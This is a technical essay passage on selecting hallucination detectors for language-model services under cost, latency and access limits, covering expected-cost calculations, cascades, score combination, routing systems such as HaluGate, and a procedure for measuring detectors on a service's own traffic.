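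The layer that SAPLMA reads is another possible cause, since a poor choice would make any competitor look better. In *PARALLAX*, a single-layer probe's score on TruthfulQA ranges from 0.611 at layer 16 to 0.718 at layer 64. *HD-NDEs* uses the last layer in its main tests, but its test of other layers suggests this made little difference. On one set of statements, SAPLMA improves from 0.682 to 0.710 at the best layer tried, well below the controlled version's 0.798 at the last layer.

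None of these comparisons uses HD-NDEs' statements to test a simple probe that averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. If that probe closed most of the accuracy gap, the benefit would come from reading more tokens, and the differential equation would add computation for little gain. HALT provides better evidence that order can matter, because its left-to-right and two-way versions read the same probabilities but differ by 0.07 in macro-F1. But that gain comes from processing the sequence better, and the summary classifiers' poor thresholds make it hard to tell how much accuracy a detector loses by ignoring order.

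## Choosing a detector for a budget

Practical limits usually rule out some detectors regardless of their accuracy. For example, a probe needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with a paid service that hides them.

### Limits that come first

If a service returns only text, the operator can't use perplexity, HALT or any probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, describe running a second model on the finished answer to get the probabilities. These reflect the second model's confidence, which may differ from the original model's.

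Sampling needs only text, but it requires control over the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. At a temperature of zero, all the samples are the same. Sampling also works badly for questions with many good answers. Valentin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a lunch recipe. The model might describe a soup in one sample and a salad in the next, and the two would contradict each other at every step even though neither is a hallucination.

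Trained detectors such as SAPLMA and DynHD require labelled answers. A few hundred labels may be enough to train a probe, since SAPLMA came close to its best score on TruthfulQA with about 250.

A latency limit mostly rules out detectors that sample several answers. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) reports that generating and comparing several answers takes about 7.6 seconds per question with Llama 3.1 8B and 46.1 seconds with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A chat service that must respond within a second can't use this method, whatever its budget. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, propose a much faster score for text-only services. It compares how prominent each word is in the answer with how common it is in general, and takes about 2.6 microseconds per token on an ordinary processor. It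 can detect out-of-place names but not a reasoning error written in the subject's usual vocabulary.

The last limit is whether the service can hold an answer back during the check. Many chat services show text as the model writes it, so a detector that needs the complete answer finishes after the user has read most of it. HaluGate, a checking system that the open-source project vLLM released in December 2025, offers four responses to a flagged answer: block it, attach a warning in the HTTP header, put a warning in the text, or only log the result. Blocking requires holding the answer back, as does a warning at the top of the text or in the header, which a server normally sends before the text. A service that streams its answers can only log the result or add a warning at the end.

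### The most accurate detector within a budget

A simple rule for a fixed budget is to take the most accurate detector that fits. By the *PARALLAX* timings for TruthfulQA, that is DRIFT-logp at a limit of 100 ms per prompt and SAPLMA at 200 ms. Accuracy should be measured as the true positive rate at a false positive rate that is acceptable for the service. The best detector by this measure may not have the highest AUROC.

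The rule ignores how far a detector's running time falls below the limit. With a two-second limit on HaluBench, it selects DRIFT over the much faster SAPLMA, although DRIFT scores only 0.004 higher, far less than the uncertainty in either score. A more sensible choice is the fastest detector whose accuracy isn't measurably below that of the best one within the limit. This still doesn't determine what the limit should be.

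### The lowest expected cost

A second rule puts computation and mistakes in the same currency. Let $c$ be the cost of computation per answer, $p$ the share of answers that are hallucinated, $M$ the cost of a missed hallucination and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Then

$$\text{expected cost per answer} = c + p\,(1-\text{TPR})\,M + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}\cdot F.$$

The best detector is the one with the lowest total. (Mixing two detectors at random can't improve on the better one here, because the mixture's total is just an average of theirs.)

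Suppose one answer in ten is hallucinated and each miss costs $1. A fast detector catches 40% of hallucinations and a slow one catches 60%. Both have the same false positive rate, so false alarms don't affect the comparison. Misses cost 6 cents per answer with the fast detector (0.1 × 0.6 × $1) and 4 cents with the slow one (0.1 × 0.4 × $1), so the slow detector is worth up to 2 cents more per answer.

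If it actually costs half a cent more, the choice depends on $p$ and $M$. The table shows what the extra accuracy is worth per answer, with the cases where it justifies the slow detector in bold:

| Share hallucinated | Miss costs $0.10 | Miss costs $1 | Miss costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.0002 | $0.002 | **$0.02** |
| 10% | $0.002 | **$0.02** | **$0.20** |
| 30% | **$0.006** | **$0.06** | **$0.60** |

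The choice flips where $p \times M$ reaches 2.5 cents.

The comparison should include using no detector, which costs $pM$ per answer. Suppose both detectors wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, and each false alarm costs 50 cents. With $p$ at 10% and $M$ at $1, using no detector costs 10 cents per answer, and the slow detector costs 6.25 cents plus computation. With $p$ at 1%, using no detector costs 1 cent, and the slow detector costs about 2.9 cents plus computation, including about 2.5 cents from false alarms. The service would then do better without the slow detector unless it raises the detector's threshold.

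The right threshold is easy to find if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 30% of the answers scored 0.3 really are hallucinated. For an answer with probability $q$, letting it through costs $qM$ on average and flagging it costs $(1-q)F$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{F}{M+F},$$

which is one third in this example. Raw scores rarely behave like probabilities. In a small test in *HalluScan*, the average gap between predicted and observed rates ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across six detectors. Valentin and colleagues therefore recalibrate every score on labelled answers before using it.

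The formula leaves out the cost of handling a caught hallucination. If a person reviews each flagged answer, the review costs money whether or not the flag was right, so $M$ should be the saving from catching a hallucination minus the cost of the review.

Computation is often a small part of the total cost. In OpenHalDet, generating five extra answers takes about 4.3 seconds of GPU time, or 0.3 cents at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. With $p$ at 10% and $M$ at $1, sampling has to catch an extra 3% of hallucinations to recover its cost. If $M$ is only 1 cent, sampling costs more than missing every hallucination would.

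False alarms can matter much more. The larger detector that Darshan and colleagues built for LLaDA catches 66% to 88% of hallucinations, depending on the dataset, at a false positive rate of up to 30%. If a service with $p$ at 10% and $M$ at $1 got the same rates, catching hallucinations would save it 6.6 to 8.8 cents per answer. At a 30% false positive rate, false alarms would cost it 0.27 × $F$ per answer. Even before counting the computation for its three denoising runs, the detector would pay for itself only if a false alarm cost less than about 24 to 33 cents.

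### The knee of the curve

A common shortcut is to pick the "knee" of the accuracy-cost curve, the point after which extra spending seems to bring little. One way to locate it is to rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, draw a line from the cheapest frontier point to the most expensive one, and take the point farthest above the line. Here are five invented detectors, all on the frontier:

| Detector | Time (ms) | Accuracy |
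|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 10 | 0.72 |
| C | 100 | 0.78 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| E | 10,000 | 0.81 |

With only A to D on the plot, the knee is at C on a linear time axis and at B on a logarithmic one. Adding E moves the knee to D on the linear axis and to C on the logarithmic one, even if nobody wants to use E and although B, C and D have not changed.

The rule also doesn't account for how much harm mistakes do. It would give a medical service and a trivia app the same recommendation from the same plot, although a missed hallucination might do a thousand times as much harm in the medical service. A knee can show where accuracy starts to level off, but I would not use it to choose the detector.

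### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap detector on every answer and a costlier one only on the answers that look doubtful. If the cheap detector costs $c_1$, the costly one $c_2$, and a share $e$ of answers goes on to the second stage, then

$$\text{average cost} = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

This never takes more compute than running both detectors on everything, but it takes more than running the more compute-intensive one alone when $e$ exceeds $1 - c_1/c_2$.

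In a hypothetical set of 10,000 answers, 1,000 are hallucinated. A fast detector takes 5 ms per answer and passes 70% of the hallucinated answers and 20% of the correct ones to a slower detector, for a total of 700 + 1,800 = 2,500 answers. The slower detector takes 2,000 ms per answer, catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. The average time per answer is 5 + 0.25 × 2,000 = 505 ms.

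The cheap detector has passed 300 hallucinated answers as safe, perhaps because the model was confident in them, and the second stage never sees them. If the costly detector performs equally well on the answers it does see, it catches 560 hallucinations instead of 800. With a miss at $1 and GPU time at $2.50 an hour, the totals are:

| | Costly detector alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $14 | $4 |
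| Hallucinations missed | 200 | 440 |
| Correct answers flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Total if a false alarm costs $0.10 | $304 | $462 |
| Total if a false alarm costs $0.50 | $664 | $534 |

The cascade saves about $10 of computation but misses another 240 hallucinations. It also raises fewer false alarms, because both detectors must flag an answer, so its total cost is lower only if each false alarm costs more than about 32 cents. Raising the expensive detector's threshold would also reduce false alarms, so a fair comparison would use the best threshold for each arrangement.

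The loss depends on how many of the same hallucinations both detectors miss. If the second detector would also have missed 200 of the 300 passed answers, the cascade catches 700. If it would have caught all 300, the cascade catches only 500. The cascade can't catch more than 700 with any second detector, because the first has already passed the other 300.

As with random mixing, the average combines two very different waits. A quarter of the answers take 2,005 ms, slightly longer than with the slower detector alone, so a cascade doesn't help a service with a strict time limit on every answer.

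### Errors that never reach the second stage

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested a cascade that starts with token entropy and sends doubtful cases to a second check, which measures how similar the question is to other questions. On 401 TruthfulQA questions, the cascade avoided 57% of the second-stage calls and scored an AUROC of 0.538, compared with 0.532 for running both checks every time. The paper describes this as matching accuracy with less computation. But both scores are close to chance, so the avoided calls would have been of little use.

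In the same paper, Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so semantic entropy did no better than chance, while token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.603. Passing these questions from token entropy to sampling would therefore replace a weak signal with none. A second stage that uses different evidence, such as a source document, has a better chance of catching what the first one missed.

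In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how many wrong answers a cheap verifier accepts in a related kind of cascade, where a small model answers every question and the verifier decides which answers to replace with a larger model's. On school mathematics, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Better models seem to make more convincing mistakes, so a verifier that worked on one model may fail when a better model replaces it.

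A stronger verifier, GPT-4.1, accepted only about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to harder problems, but it rejected 46% of all answers. Rajput and colleagues conclude that using a stronger verifier to remove the blind spot cancels the saving, but this seems to attribute too much of the expense to the verifier. The small model got 39% of the problems wrong, so even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39% of its answers. The figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about 15% of the correct answers, and that most of the expense came from using a model that was wrong so often.

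Their most worrying result is that a verifier used for monitoring can greatly underestimate the error rate. They repeatedly retrained a small model on corrected versions of the answers that the verifier had rejected. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% as measured by the verifier, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Detecting such errors requires labeling some of the answers that the verifier has accepted.

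*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) adds that a system can look reliable by escalating almost every request. It recommends reporting coverage, the share of requests that get an answer, alongside selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If the service in the worked example withholds every flagged answer, the compute-heavy detector alone gives 83% coverage with a 2.4% error rate, while the cascade gives 92.6% coverage with a 4.8% error rate. Which is better depends on how harmful an unanswered question is compared with a wrong answer.

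### Combining scores

Instead of running detectors in turn, a service can run several on every answer and combine their scores. Valentin and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published an early version of this with an explicit budget. They calibrate each score, then fit a logistic regression that takes all of them as input. For a budget $B$, they look for the set of scores $S$ with the lowest error on labelled validation data:

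$$\min_{S}\ \text{loss}(S) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le B.$$

Ten scores give only 1,023 possible sets, so a computer can try them all. This took 1.8 seconds on one processor.

They measure cost in calls to a language model. These are their results for Mistral 7B's answers to TriviaQA:

| Method | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score with one call | 1 | 74.9% |
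| Best combination within three calls | 3 | 75.4% |
| Best combination within five calls | 5 | 80.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 10 | 80.1% |
| All scores combined | more than 10 | 85.9% |

Three of the weaker scores get 68.9%, which is apparently what labelling every answer the same way would get. The five-call combination matches SelfCheckGPT with half the computation, although its probabilities are slightly less accurate. In a separate test on answers from the larger Mixtral model, combining SelfCheckGPT with self-evaluation did as well with three calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine.

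The gains on other datasets were smaller. On HaluEval summaries, the full combination raised accuracy from 69.4% to 70.8%, and two calls were enough to match it. On BIG-bench, a mixed collection of tasks, combining scores raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.9% but lowered F1 from 0.647 to 0.597.

Adding up the compute for each score separately can overstate the total, because two sampling methods can share the same ten answers. The second method then adds little beyond its own comparisons, so a budget calculation should count the samples only once.

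*PARALLAX* found much less benefit from combining. It trained a logistic regression on the outputs of four of its own detectors, including DRIFT, and compared the result with the best single one. Leaving out the two datasets where the paper attributes the gains to giveaways in the wording, the AUROCs are:

| Dataset | Best single detector | Combination | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.729 | 0.698 | −0.031 |
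| Legal questions | 0.530 | 0.510 | −0.020 |
| RAGTruth | 0.571 | 0.509 | −0.062 |
| HaluBench | 0.915 | 0.956 | +0.041 |

The combination did worse than its best single detector on all four datasets, including HaluBench, where it had appeared to give a gain. One of the four detectors, which compares hidden states just before and after the answer, scores 0.966 on HaluBench by itself.

The combination is barely above chance on legal questions, which is odd because that same detector scores 0.97 on them. The paper attributes the 0.97 to the wording, but a regression should learn to rely on a detector this good, whatever the reason it works. The fitting may have gone wrong, or the combination may have used a different version of the detector.

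The two papers can both be right. Valentin and colleagues combined different kinds of signals, such as agreement between samples and the model's opinion of its own answer, and had about 14,000 TriviaQA answers for fitting the combination. The four detectors in *PARALLAX* all use the same hidden states, and some of the datasets have only 400 training answers. Combining detectors helps little when they make the same mistakes, and fitting on a small training set can easily give a poor detector too much weight. Rathmayr and colleagues got an improvement by averaging a probe with a text classifier, which fits this explanation because the two differ in kind and an average needs no fitting.

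### Choosing the detector in advance

The router in *HalluScan* picks one detector for each answer before running any of them. It estimates risk using features such as question complexity and answer length. High-risk answers go to self-evaluation, medium-risk ones to self-consistency and low-risk ones to an entailment model. The router takes less than 50 ms to choose.

The results differ between versions of the paper. In one set, the saving is 2.0 times, with the time per query falling from 18.5 to 9.4 seconds and the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85. In the other, the saving is about 1.7 times, and the AUROC falls from 0.688 to an estimated 0.634.

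The entailment model's role also reversed between the two sets of results. In the first, it was the most accurate detector and one of the slowest, so the router used it only for riskier answers. In the second, it uses the least compute, is one of the less accurate detectors, and gets the low-risk answers. The first set covers only 24 questions, and judging by the second, a router built on it would have sent answers to the wrong detectors.

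HaluGate decides even earlier whether to check an answer, using only the user's request. Its first stage separates requests that call for fact-checking, such as "When was Einstein born?", from those that don't, such as a request for a poem. For factual requests, a second stage compares the answer with what the model received from a tool or document. A token classifier marks passages that appear unsupported, and an entailment model then checks each one and removes the mark from those the source supports.

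In vLLM's own measurements, the first stage takes about 12 ms and the whole process takes 76 ms at the median. The figure for slow cases, 162 ms, is the sum of each component's 99th percentile, which probably overstates the true one because the components are seldom all slow at once. Long documents take more time, with detection taking about 365 ms for 16,000 tokens of context, according to the same post.

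*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a paper on the larger system that includes HaluGate, gives the expected cost as

$$C_{\text{first}} + p_{\text{factual}}\left(C_{\text{detect}} + k\,C_{\text{explain}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{factual}}$ is the share of requests that need checking and $k$ is the average number of marked passages. vLLM claims a 72.2% gain in efficiency when about 35% of requests are not factual. Skipping 35% of the checks can't save more than 35% of their cost. With the median times and one marked passage, the average falls from 64 ms to about 54 ms, a saving of 16%. The saving approaches 35% only when the checks take far longer than the first stage. The larger figure may also count factual requests with no source to check against, which skip detection too, but vLLM doesn't explain it.

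Accuracy is a bigger concern than speed. The token classifier alone has an F1 of 59% and, according to vLLM, misses nearly half of hallucinations. The entailment model can remove false alarms but can't recover a passage that the classifier never marked. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the two models combined. The first stage adds more misses because it exempts requests for code, where a model can easily invent a function that doesn't exist.

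### Measuring detectors on one's own traffic

Published error rates may not carry over to a new service, so the expected-cost formula needs local measurements. A modest test can supply them:

1. Draw a random sample of real requests and answers, and have people label the answers. If one in ten is hallucinated, 1,500 answers give about 150 hallucinations. A true positive rate of 60% then has a 95% range of about ±8 points, enough to separate it from 40% but not from 63%.
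2. Discard the detectors that the limits on access, latency and streaming rule out. Add some free baselines, such as the length of the answer. On the mathematics problems in Liu's tests, length had an AUROC of 0.849 for spotting wrong answers, well above the 0.724 for token entropy.
3. Use one part of the sample to fit the detectors and set their thresholds, and the other part to measure their true and false positive rates.
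4. Time each detector on the hardware and batch sizes it will use, with preparation, fitting and scoring recorded separately. Li and colleagues warn that a zero in their table for extra calls or tokens doesn't mean zero computation, because a detector may still need stored probabilities or hidden states.
5. Work out the expected cost of each detector, and of using none, for low and high estimates of $M$ and $F$. If the same detector wins throughout, more precise estimates aren't needed.
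6. Before building a cascade, run both stages on every answer in the sample. This shows how many hallucinations the first stage would have hidden from the second.
7. After launch, keep labelling a random sample of the answers that the detector passes, and repeat the test when the model or the mix of requests changes. In the cascade example, 300 of the 7,500 answers passed by the cheap detector are hallucinated, so a sample of 500 would contain about 20.
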